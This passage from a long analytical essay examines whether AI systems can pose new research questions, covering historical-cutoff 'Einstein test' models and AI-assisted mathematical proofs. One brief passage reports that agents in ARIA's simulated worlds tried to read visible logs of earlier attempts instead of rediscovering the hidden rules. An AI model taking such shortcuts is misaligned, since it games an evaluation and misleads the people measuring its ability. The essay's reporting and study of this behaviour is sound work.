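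MICDE also argues that once the evidence for an answer exists, progress depends on "deciding to attack it" and using enough computation. If so, the agents' search was an attempt to automate part of that decision. Other groups still leave the choice of problem to people. Discovered Materials, a start-up, asked academics to write five problems in materials science and offers \$1 million for solutions. Its co-founder Advaith Sridhar says in Fernholz's *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems* that knowing the right questions is very difficult in this field. Agents worked on each problem for several days without getting far, so execution is not yet routine there either.

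### Do the models keep having the same ideas?

If agents are to supply research questions, the variety of their suggestions matters. Si and colleagues' agent generated 4,000 ideas for each topic, but only about 200 were distinct.

Wen and colleagues measured variety by sorting their agents' ideas into 11 families and calculating the Shannon entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of agents working on family $i$. If nine agents work on nine different families, $H$ is 3.17 bits. If six work on one family and three on another, it is only 0.92. Variety collapsed quickly in the group without assigned directions, but not in the group with them.

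Chen and colleagues' agents chose even more similar methods in some of the August runs. For sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken beliefs, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own better answers, an approach that builds on a well-known earlier paper. Yet scores kept rising while variety stayed flat or declined slightly, and teams that explored more widely did not do better. By contrast, an earlier study of agents in machine-learning competitions, *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (2025), found that better agents had more varied ideas and that changing how varied the ideas were changed the results.

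Variety probably helps until a team finds a good approach, after which refining that approach helps more. In the August runs, the literature already contained good approaches, which would not be the case for a question nobody had asked before.

The agents can also produce more original methods when required to. Chen and colleagues ran a version in which an LLM judge rejected any method that was not novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, so by this measure the agents' ordinary methods were already about as novel as the researchers'. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

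It is still unclear whether larger models repeat one another more. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that AI-generated ideas for new products resemble each other more than human ones do, but that the similarity is lower in newer models, with few exceptions. Better prompts also reduce it, and agents that deliberately explore different parts of the idea space came close to human variety. These results count against the view that language models inherently produce similar ideas. But Schapiro's team found less variety in more capable models, and Bisht and colleagues found that switching between providers added few new ideas. None of these studies varied model size alone.

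## Can a model rediscover a scientific revolution from earlier knowledge?

Scientific revolutions are rare and can take decades to recognise, so researchers can't easily test whether AI systems can start one. Instead, they can build a historical-cutoff model, trained only on text from before a past revolution, and see whether it arrives at the new framework. Judges then know what a good answer looks like, and the model can't have memorised it.

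### Where the idea came from

In *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, complained that AI benchmarks consist of hard questions with known answers. Wolf had been an excellent student but, by his own account, became a mediocre researcher because he found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks developers are training models to be good students in the same way. In a postscript, he suggested testing a model on a discovery too recent for it to know about, to see whether it starts asking the right questions.

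How hard this test would be depends on what counts as a paradigm shift, and Wolf uses two standards. He says that such shifts happen once or twice a year, and gives the use of the bacterial defence system CRISPR to edit genes as an example. But he also says that the equivalent in Go would be inventing the game itself. Researchers could find a few test cases among recent discoveries if they used the looser standard, but would probably have to look much further back for cases that meet the stricter one.

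At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have.

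The choice of 1911 makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein had published the idea that acceleration and gravity are equivalent in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to calculate how much the sun bends starlight. Much of the leap that Zahavy thinks LLMs can't make would therefore already be in the training data. But the 1911 calculation gave only half the right angle, because Einstein did not yet know that gravity also curves space. For light that just grazes the sun, the two theories predict

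$$\delta_{1911} = \frac{2GM}{c^2R} \approx 0.87'' \qquad\qquad \delta_{1915} = \frac{4GM}{c^2R} \approx 1.75''$$

where $M$ and $R$ are the sun's mass and radius and the angles are in seconds of arc. A model with a 1911 cutoff would have to get from the first result to the second, and to the theory behind it. To test whether it could think of the equivalence principle, the cutoff would have to be before the 1907 paper.

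### A protocol for the Einstein test

In May 2026, David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld set out a protocol in *Communications of the ACM*:

1. The developers submit their system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough that the developers don't know about in advance. It puts together all the knowledge available before the breakthrough, and the system may use this for training and consult it during the test.
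3. The testing team points the system towards the unsolved problems of the time.
4. Experts act as its research assistants. If the system asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, they give it the result. If the experiment wasn't possible, they say so, and the system may design another approach, which the experts must then have carried out.
5. The test ends when the system says it has succeeded, asserts a wrong answer or gives up. To pass, it needs a solution formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

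The protocol warns the testing team against acting as a "guiding hand", for example by highlighting facts whose importance became clear only after the discovery. Such guidance is hard to avoid, even in the protocol's own examples. One is to ask a system with pre-1905 knowledge to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. The equations of Lorentz and others contained hints of this effect, but nobody observed it until decades after Einstein predicted it, so a physicist in 1904 would not have listed it among the unsolved problems.

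The rule about wrong answers is also too strict. Einstein would have failed it because of his mistaken equations of 1913. A fairer rule would let a system retract an answer, as long as the judges haven't told it the answer is wrong.

Formal equivalence may be too lenient a test of rediscovery. By 1904 Lorentz had almost the same equations as special relativity for how lengths and times change with motion, but, as Asimov Press points out, he kept the ether. A system that reproduced his work could match much of Einstein's mathematics without replacing the older framework. Judges would need to check what the system takes the equations to apply to. Lorentz attributed them to the way electromagnetic forces act on matter, while Einstein applied them to every physical process.

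The research assistant is the best part of the protocol because the experiments a system requests would show which quantities it treats as important, and therefore how it frames the problem, even if it never finds the theory.

### "Independent pulses" of light

Nobody has yet run the full protocol, but Philip Ball described some simpler attempts in a *Nature* feature in September 2026. According to 张's summary of the feature, the independent researcher Michael Hla wanted to see whether a model could produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity from pre-1900 text. His model, Machina Mirabilis, has about 3.3 billion parameters, and he trained it on about 22 billion tokens.

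Hla gave the model descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, as well as Einstein's thought experiment about an elevator. In response to the photoelectric effect, the model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which resembles Einstein's light quanta. But it did not develop the idea, and most of its other answers failed. It could write plausible sentences about physics, but mostly by imitating historical texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

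The model may have copied the idea of pulses too. In the late 1890s, the physicist George Stokes proposed that X-rays were a succession of independent pulses in the ether, and training text from before 1900 could easily have included this proposal. Each of his pulses spread out like any other wave, so they were not quanta.

A good follow-up would have been to ask the model how the voltage needed to stop the electrons depends on the light's frequency, as Einstein's theory predicted. Without such a prediction, it's hard to tell a near miss from a lucky phrase. Luck also becomes more likely with every attempt. If only one answer in 500 contained a suggestive phrase of this kind, the chance of finding at least one among 1,000 answers would be

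$$1 - 0.998^{1000} \approx 0.86$$

So we would need to know how many answers Hla collected, and how often the model proposes pulses when they are the wrong explanation.

The elevator thought experiment is an even bigger hint, because it already contains Einstein's key step. A model that completed the argument would have shown that it can work out the consequences of someone else's framing.

### A larger model that knows too much

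Talkie was the largest of these models that its creators, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, knew of in April 2026. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Its cutoff is too late for a test on relativity or the origins of quantum mechanics, but they suggest testing it on later ideas, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. They have not yet reported such a test.

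One obstacle is leakage, the presence of later knowledge in the training text. Levine and colleagues filtered their documents for anachronisms, but talkie can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. 张 reports that it can even answer some questions about the 1950s. Old books cause leakage when they have newer additions. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a preface added in 1960.

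Poor text recognition is the other obstacle. Every page from before 1931 had to be scanned and converted into text by software, which often garbles it. In controlled experiments, models trained on text from conventional software achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer software based on AI models makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts, which the training text must exclude. Equations are probably harder to recognise than prose, so the loss in performance may be greater for physics than these averages.

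*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a newer model trained on 54 billion tokens with a cutoff of 1913. The researchers tested it for leakage by asking about historical events from 1700 to 2025. By their looser standard, its two instruction-tuned versions recalled 0.3% and 0.6% of the events after its cutoff, and the tuned version of talkie recalled 0.9% of those after 1930. These rates understate the leakage because the models also miss many events from before their cutoffs. By the same standard, talkie recalled only 53.3% of earlier events, so the leaked share of its knowledge is closer to $0.9/53.3 \approx 1.7\%$.

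Even a small leak of later text could invalidate an Einstein test if it described the theory the model is meant to discover. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that began before 1913. Their source had dated later volumes by the year the series started. Scientific journals are also published as series, so the same mistake could easily let in a paper on general relativity.

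Luo and colleagues suggest using such models for the Einstein test but did not run it. Other recent models are even further from being able to take it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese with an 1840 cutoff, meant for studying historical language and knowledge cutoffs.

### Why these failures say little about scale

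Luo and colleagues also gave several models multiple-choice questions from grade-school science exams, an easy set and a harder one. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%:

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easy questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
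| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Machina Mirabilis did no better than guessing on the harder questions. A model at this level was very unlikely to invent quantum mechanics, so its failure is little evidence of what a frontier model could do with the same knowledge. The modern wording of the questions puts the historical models at a disadvantage, but probably not a large one, since rewriting the questions in older English on another test raised Machina Mirabilis's score by only four points.

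The historical models are weak even on their own period. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark about representing the past, the tuned version of talkie scores 22.6 for knowledge, compared with 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The untuned version is the best model when the task is only to judge how likely a given answer is. Talkie seems to have learned the style of the period much better than its content.

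Developers can't simply build a frontier-sized version, because there isn't enough old text. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which for Hla's 22 billion tokens would mean a model of only 1.1 billion parameters. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. By the same rule, a trillion tokens would suit a model with 50 billion parameters. Training takes roughly $6ND$ operations for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens:

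$$6 \times (5\times10^{10}) \times 10^{12} = 3\times10^{23}$$

This is about 15 times what talkie needed and nearly 700 times what a single pass over Hla's data takes. The range is wide enough to show a trend, but it ends at the 2022 level.

Very little of the available text is physics. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training data, and nearly all the rest is books. The text is also in English, but Planck, Wien and Einstein published most of their important early papers in German. A model trained on this text learns much less about the problems of physics in 1905 than Einstein knew.

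The closest thing to evidence about scale is a test in which Levine and colleagues asked models to write Python programs. They trained pairs of models of increasing size, one model in each pair on pre-1931 text and the other on the modern web. Each model saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. The historical models did far worse than the modern ones but improved slowly and steadily with scale. All the historical models' correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. One model turned a message-encoding program into a decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This shows that scale helps models use an unfamiliar system, but the researchers supplied both the system and the problem.

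### A more informative experiment

To learn something about scale, researchers would need to train several sizes of model on the same historical text and give each one different amounts of help. For light quanta, the levels might be:

| Level | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The literature, and a request for problems worth studying |
| 1 | An instruction to study light and radiation |
| 2 | Ten observations, including the photoelectric effect |
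| 3 | The photoelectric effect alone |
| 4 | The effect, and a suggestion to compare radiation with a gas |

Hla's prompt about the photoelectric effect is at level 3, and his elevator prompt is at the equivalent of level 4. At both levels, a person has already chosen the decisive phenomenon. On the narrowing view, larger models should need less and less help. On the structural view, they should improve at levels 3 and 4 but keep failing at levels 0 to 2, where they have to decide what is worth explaining.

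The ten observations at level 2 should include some that led to no new theory. In 1903, for example, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which did not exist. A model that proposed a revolution to explain every observation would eventually be right about light, but its answers to the false leads would show that it was proposing revolutions indiscriminately.

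A modern twin for each model would also be useful, with the same design but trained on web text, as Levine and colleagues have for talkie. The twin will have been trained on text about light quanta, so if it can't work through the argument even at level 4, a model of that size is too weak for the test, and the historical model's failure isn't evidence about how models frame problems.

Researchers could use a single 1900 cutoff to test a model on many discoveries, such as light quanta, special relativity, the atomic nucleus and continental drift, with a research assistant supplying later measurements on request. One success could be luck, so they would need several discoveries, and even eight is a small sample. If a small model made two of the eight and a large one made five, two equally capable models would still differ by at least that much about 30% of the time. Recording how much help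 each model needed for each discovery would tell researchers more than counting successes.

Models will look for shortcuts. ARIA, a British research funding agency, tests agents in simulated worlds with hidden rules. ARIA (2026) reports that in early runs, when logs of previous attempts were visible, agents sometimes tried to read them instead of rediscovering the rules.

A big advantage of simulated worlds over historical text is that researchers can use frontier models. Nobody has written about the hidden rules, so only the logs could leak. But the designers of a world decide what can be measured in it, which may give away part of the framing.

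*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) turns real discoveries into puzzles by removing the technical terms. This method also works with any model, but a model that has read about a discovery may recognise it without the terms, and whoever wrote the puzzle knew which details mattered.

Wolf's original suggestion avoids both problems, because every frontier model is a historical-cutoff model for discoveries made after its training. But it is hard to find a recent enough revolution and to be sure that its main ideas weren't already circulating before the model was trained.

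### Is the test too hard?

Elon Musk reportedly objected that the Einstein test demands more than human-level ability. *The Einstein Test* (2025), a forerunner of the May 2026 protocol, supports this objection. It presented the test as one of superintelligence and argued that a machine that passed would at least match some of the greatest minds in history. Hassabis could reply that Einstein was human, so a system with all human abilities should have his too.

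Both sides have a point because they mean different things by "human-level". Suppose that one physicist in 1,000 would have found special relativity if given the chance. A model exactly as good as a typical physicist, with 50 independent attempts, would succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$$

It would therefore fail the test 95% of the time, even though it could do a physicist's job. Passing would be impressive, but failing is only weak evidence that a model frames problems worse than most researchers do.

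One remedy is to include easier discoveries from the same period. Many physicists around 1900 posed good questions that led to useful papers but not to a revolution. A model that could pose such questions but not invent relativity would meet only the lower standard.

### Is AI moving away from theory?

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, argue that the most visible AI work in physics is moving in the wrong direction for revolutionary discoveries. In their rough history, people first predicted patterns, as the Maya did with eclipses, then found laws such as Kepler's, and finally built theories on principles, as Einstein did. AI started at the second stage and moved back to the first. Early programs such as BACON found explicit formulas, while recent successes such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast predict very well without providing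 a theory.

They sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories:

- Category A is a new solution or capability, such as a better weather forecast.
- Category B is a new equation or law.
- Category C is a new mathematical framework or principle, such as general relativity.

Shalyt and colleagues found no AI discovery in category C. They think models lack the skill to judge how much an idea might achieve for the effort it would take. They don't blame a lack of creativity, since a large enough search will always turn up something new. The training-signal argument applies to frameworks too, because great physicists rarely write down how they judge ideas this way, so models have little to learn the skill from.

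The trend is weaker evidence. AlphaFold's success at prediction doesn't show what a system built to look for principles could do. Shalyt and colleagues acknowledge that the trend reflects people's incentives and is not a law of AI. They chose the examples and did not count contributions by category and year. Their category B includes recent formulas for particle collisions that LLMs helped to derive, so not all recent work has moved away from explicit theory. None of this evidence distinguishes the effect of scale from the effect of developers' choices about what to build.

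Their proposals are mostly about training. They want systems that propose questions, hold on to an unpopular idea long enough to test it, and use algebra software to check whether a candidate theory is consistent. They also suggest a "reverse" theorem prover, which would revise its axioms whenever they led to a contradiction or disagreed with data, instead of keeping them fixed as an ordinary prover does. 张 reports a similar view from Mullainathan, who thinks a future AI scientist will need to combine human knowledge, real-world data and an understanding of how to manipulate mathematical objects. If they are right, a larger language model won't be enough, but a different kind of system might be.

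Shalyt and colleagues also suggest that historical-cutoff tests could help explain a future lack of discoveries. If AI systems still haven't produced a new fundamental theory in ten years, they may be incapable of it, or the remaining theories may be too complicated or impossible to test. A system that could rediscover relativity but found nothing comparable today would point to the second explanation.

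A possible example of category C has since appeared. In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity. He worked on it extensively with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the preprint claims to give finite answers to calculations that normally give infinities and to recover Einstein's equations at low energies. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that he attributed to the AI, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the paper a "publicity stunt". Even if the theory holds up, someone would have to check the record of the collaboration to establish whether Chandrasekaran or the model supplied its central idea.

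## Do AI results in mathematics contain new concepts?

AI systems have gone further in mathematics than in physics, partly because a computer can check a proof without waiting for an experiment. In 2026 they settled several famous problems. To judge whether they went beyond execution, we need to know who posed each problem, whether the solution needed a new definition or method, and how mathematicians assess the solution.

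### A program that invented concepts and then stalled

Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician (AM), the subject of his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford, had no problem to solve. It started with about 115 elementary concepts, mostly to do with sets, and roughly 250 heuristics, and it had to develop whatever looked interesting. It worked in a loop:

1. Take the task with the highest priority from a list, such as finding examples of a concept.
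2. Find the heuristics that are relevant to this task and apply them.
3. Record the results, which might be examples, a conjecture or a new concept.
4. Add any new tasks that the heuristics suggest, with reasons that determine their priority.

One of AM's heuristics was to look at extreme cases. Once AM had the concept of a divisor, this heuristic led it to numbers with very few divisors. Only the number 1 has a single divisor. Numbers with exactly two are the primes, and numbers with exactly three, such as 4 and 9, are the squares of primes. AM later conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture.

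After this promising start, most of AM's new concepts were dull. Lenat at first blamed the heuristics, because he had written them for sets and simple arithmetic and AM could not replace them with better ones for number theory. His next program, Eurisko, could change its own heuristics.

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna (1984) compared Lenat's general description of AM with the details in his thesis and found that the two did not match. Some of the most important discoveries seemed to depend on special-purpose rules or on steps Lenat had not properly explained, so readers could not tell how much AM had discovered on its own.

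In a paper published the same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown gave a better explanation of both the successes and the stall. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp and made new ones by changing the old ones slightly. For example, one program tests whether two lists are equal by comparing their first items and then applying the same test to the rest. Without the comparison of first items, it tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is a step towards the concept of number. Small changes often produced something meaningful because Lisp is close to mathematics. But as AM moved away from its starting concepts, the programs grew longer, and small changes to them mostly produced nonsense.

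Modern language models are not tied to one notation in this way. They were also trained on far more mathematics than AM contained, which makes it harder to tell a new concept from an old one used in an unfamiliar setting.

### A counterexample to Erdős

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős found a way to get

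$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, and he conjectured that every arrangement has this limitation. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many $n$, there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero.

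People had already framed the unit distance problem, which OpenAI gave the model in a collection of Erdős's questions used as a test. Nine mathematicians checked and simplified the model's proof. Its method is more interesting, and *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains what was new in it.

Erdős's construction uses a grid of points with whole-number coordinates and a distance that occurs in many directions. One such distance is $\sqrt{65}$, because $65 = 1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2$. Varying the signs and order of the numbers in each pair gives 16 directions, so each point well inside the grid has 16 neighbours at that distance. Shrinking the grid by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$ turns these distances into unit distances.

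The number 65 works well because its prime factors split when we write each point $(a,b)$ as the complex number $a+bi$:

$$5 = (2+i)(2-i) \qquad\qquad 13 = (3+2i)(3-2i)$$

Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a number of length $\sqrt{65}$, such as $(2+i)(3+2i) = 4+7i$ or $(2+i)(3-2i) = 8-i$. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of directions, so $5\times13\times17 = 1105$ gives 32 directions. But it also lengthens the distance, so the grid must be larger, and the gain in the exponent shrinks.

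Erdős kept the same number system and used more and more primes. The AI proof keeps the primes fixed and uses larger and larger number systems. In the mathematicians' simplified version, it works like this:

1. Take a sequence of number systems whose size $f$ grows without limit. A number in one of these systems has $f$ complex coordinates. The numbers $a+bi$ are the case $f=1$.
2. Choose a prime, such as 101, that splits into $f$ pairs of factors in each system. If each pair offers $k+1$ choices, there are $(k+1)^f$ combinations.
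3. Sort the combinations into classes. If there are $h$ classes, at least one contains $(k+1)^f/h$ combinations or more. Comparing combinations within this class yields about that many numbers whose length is exactly 1 in every coordinate.
4. Collect the points of the system (suitably scaled) that lie within a fixed range, and keep only one of their coordinates. This gives points in an ordinary plane, and any two that differ by a number from step 3 are one unit apart.

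The result is a set of at most $A^f$ points with at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(AB)^f$ unit distances, where $A$ and $B$ are constants greater than 1. If $N = A^f$, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(AB)^f = \tfrac{1}{2}N^{\,1+\log B/\log A}$$

The gain in the exponent is $\log B/\log A$, which stays the same as $f$ grows. In the mathematicians' worked example it is only about $6\times10^{-38}$, but any fixed gain eventually exceeds one that shrinks to zero. OpenAI reports that Will Sawin, one of the nine, has since raised the gain to 0.014.

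The construction works only if the number of classes $h$ doesn't grow too fast. Mathematicians already knew how to ensure this by using sequences of number systems that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved to exist in the 1960s.

### How new was the idea?

Other researchers had already used such sequences to build error-correcting codes and to pack spheres, and Step 3 resembles an argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. The new part was using number systems of growing size for a question about points in a plane. Sawin explains that this was hard to see because any single larger system gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had looked for a counterexample by varying the system while limiting its size. He had thought of letting the size grow but found it "a very scary dynamic".

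This redescribes the problem in new variables, which is the fourth of the five levels. The model's recorded reasoning includes the question of whether the enormous complexity of the best arrangements was "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". But somebody else had posed the problem, and the new variables came from a neighbouring field.

The experts' assessments differ mainly in emphasis. Arul Shankar credits AI models with "original ingenious ideas". 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan calls the result a real conceptual advance that introduced small new abstractions, though it built on ideas already in the literature. Thomas Bloom was less surprised once he learned that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof. He points out that the counterexample brought no powerful new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed.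 Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a team with the nine mathematicians' expertise would have found the counterexample in a similar amount of time, but that nobody had a reason to assemble such a team.

Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take $k$ bits to write down and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

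$$2^k + t$$

because an expert without the hints could try all $2^k$ possibilities. For this proof, his hints are to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to use number systems of growing size with primes that stay small. He thinks the list is fairly short. His hunch is that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related problem, the number of *different* distances among $n$ points, would need a much longer one.

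This is a useful measure of how hard a proof is to find, but it is less useful for judging new concepts, because a short hint can introduce one, such as treating acceleration and gravity as the same thing. Gowers recognises that surprising hints should count for more than their length, but it is hard to say how much more.

Some evidence suggests that other models could have found the idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was already available in April. The system worked on the problem without internet access and, after 15 rounds of exploration, produced a 22-page draft with the same central architecture as OpenAI's solution. However, the researchers ran it after OpenAI's announcement, so they knew the problem was worth trying.

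### A conjecture about polynomials

The strongest candidate for a new method comes from a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. The conjecture concerns a low-degree polynomial $p$ whose variables are random bits and whose value is always between 0 and 1. According to the conjecture, if $p$ varies appreciably, it must have a variable with substantial influence, which is a measure of how much $p$ changes when that bit flips. The average of $n$ bits has no influential variable when $n$ is large, but it is not a counterexample because its variance is only $1/(4n)$.

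Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains how this limits quantum computers:

1. If a quantum algorithm looks up $T$ bits to answer a yes-or-no question, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most $2T$.
2. An ordinary computer can find the most influential bit in this polynomial and look it up.
3. It repeats this until no influential bit is left. If the conjecture is true, the polynomial is then nearly constant, so the computer knows the answer.

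In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof that every bounded polynomial of degree $d$ with constant variance has a variable with an influence of at least about $1/d^6$. This would mean that an ordinary computer needs only polynomially more look-ups than a quantum one on most random inputs. The company used its own research system with an unreleased Anthropic model, and the first complete proof appeared on the third day of the run, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026).

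People had already translated the problem into polynomials, the step that 72news.ru (2026), relaying a report in *New Scientist*, describes as the key to the proof. Aaronson traces the link between quantum algorithms and polynomials to a 1998 paper, and he and Ambainis stated their conjecture in terms of polynomials.

The proof seems to contain more new mathematics than the Erdős counterexample. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) organises it into four main steps and connects each to earlier work. It starts with an "antipodal routing lemma", extends it to a more general routing lemma, and uses that to prove two inequalities, the second of which leads to the conjecture. According to 72news.ru's summary, Blanc, Docter and colleagues describe the proof as combining known ideas in a completely new and more complex way. The computer scientist Shachar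 Lovett thinks other mathematicians can adopt its techniques. If they do, the routing lemma could become a standard tool.

The proof is probably correct. Infobae reports that Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, accepted the four final theorems. One of these depends on a result by other researchers that nobody has formalised, and a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture. Aaronson believes the proof because Lean checked it and experts have worked through the argument, though he does not yet understand it himself. He also thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years.

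### Proofs that nobody has digested

New concepts are much harder to find in a proof that nobody understands. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reported in November that mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but had not fully checked it. Much of the public argument has been about who deserves credit, which does little to show whether the proof contains a new idea.

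In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. The company warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Aaronson singles out several recent AI results, including a new lower bound on the difficulty of computing the permanent (a relative of the determinant), a disproof of Connes' rigidity conjecture and a construction of non-sofic groups. The last of these shows that a result can be new without introducing a new concept. Mikhail Gromov had defined the property now called "sofic" in 1999, and mathematicians already wanted to know whether every group had it. The AI system found a remarkable example of a group that doesn't.

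The most famous of these results is also the hardest to read. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The conjecture, made in 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which control how the primes are distributed, lie on a single line. He released only a Lean version of the proof, which contains about 175,000 files, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

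The next day, the organisation that develops Lean said it had full confidence in the proof, as did the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematical library. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge puts a written version at 60,000 pages, after first claiming over 250,000, which he later called a joke. He suspects that most of the proof is unnecessary. The Clay Mathematics Institute's \$1 million prize requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years.

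Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude made rapid progress near the end. Newsbricks' *Anthropic Claude Solved the 167-Year-Old Riemann Hypothesis* adds that this approach resembled a simpler mathematical setting and that some of Claude's contributions went beyond his expertise. That setting may be function fields, where André Weil proved a version of the hypothesis in the 1940s. Mathematicians have long wanted to extend his proof to ordinary numbers, and many expected this to need a new framework. If Claude found one, that would be the best example so far of paradigm invention by an AI system, but it may instead have found a very long proof that doesn't need one.

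Nobody can say yet which of these happened. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, had not seen the manuscript when he told AFP that he didn't think any human was about to find this proof and that he expected simpler ones to follow. Alpöge himself has not mastered all the mathematics in the manuscript. Tian and Narayanan point out that formal verification does not explain the ideas behind a result.

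### Have machines posed conjectures that people took up?

Computer programs produced new mathematical questions long before language models. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that generated conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points and links. It compared numerical properties of known graphs, looked for inequalities that held in all of them, and discarded those that added nothing new. One conjecture was that the average distance between two points in a connected graph is never greater than the size of the largest set of points with no links between them. The question was new, and Fan Chung, a leading mathematician, thought it worth answering and proved the conjecture in 1988. But Fajtlowicz had chosen the properties that Graffiti could compare.

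In 2021, researchers at DeepMind and several universities trained a network to predict one property of a knot, its signature, from geometric measurements, then examined which measurements most affected its predictions. This showed the mathematicians where to look for a relationship, but they themselves combined the measurements into a new quantity, the "natural slope", and conjectured that it is close to twice the signature. Their first version of the conjecture was wrong, but they proved a corrected one.

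Neither case shows what the models of 2026 can do, and nobody has a good test of it. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but they tested only proofs because they had no way to measure the rest. Together, the four AI systems in their June benchmark solved seven of the ten problems and found novel arguments for three of them. The argument for a problem about random differential equations impressed the referees. Three systems solved another problem by adapting an earlier proof of a similar result by the problem's author, and several of the solutions copied that proof's wording without citing it. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem contributed by Guth.

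### Frameworks as a by-product of solving problems

On one reading of these results, AI systems solve hard problems without new frameworks because they draw on more of the literature than any person knows and try unlikely approaches for longer. The Erdős counterexample fits this reading well. Bloom writes that to find it, a mathematician would have needed, among other things, a willingness to doubt Erdős, patience with an unpromising generalisation and knowledge of a distant field, none of which involves inventing a framework.

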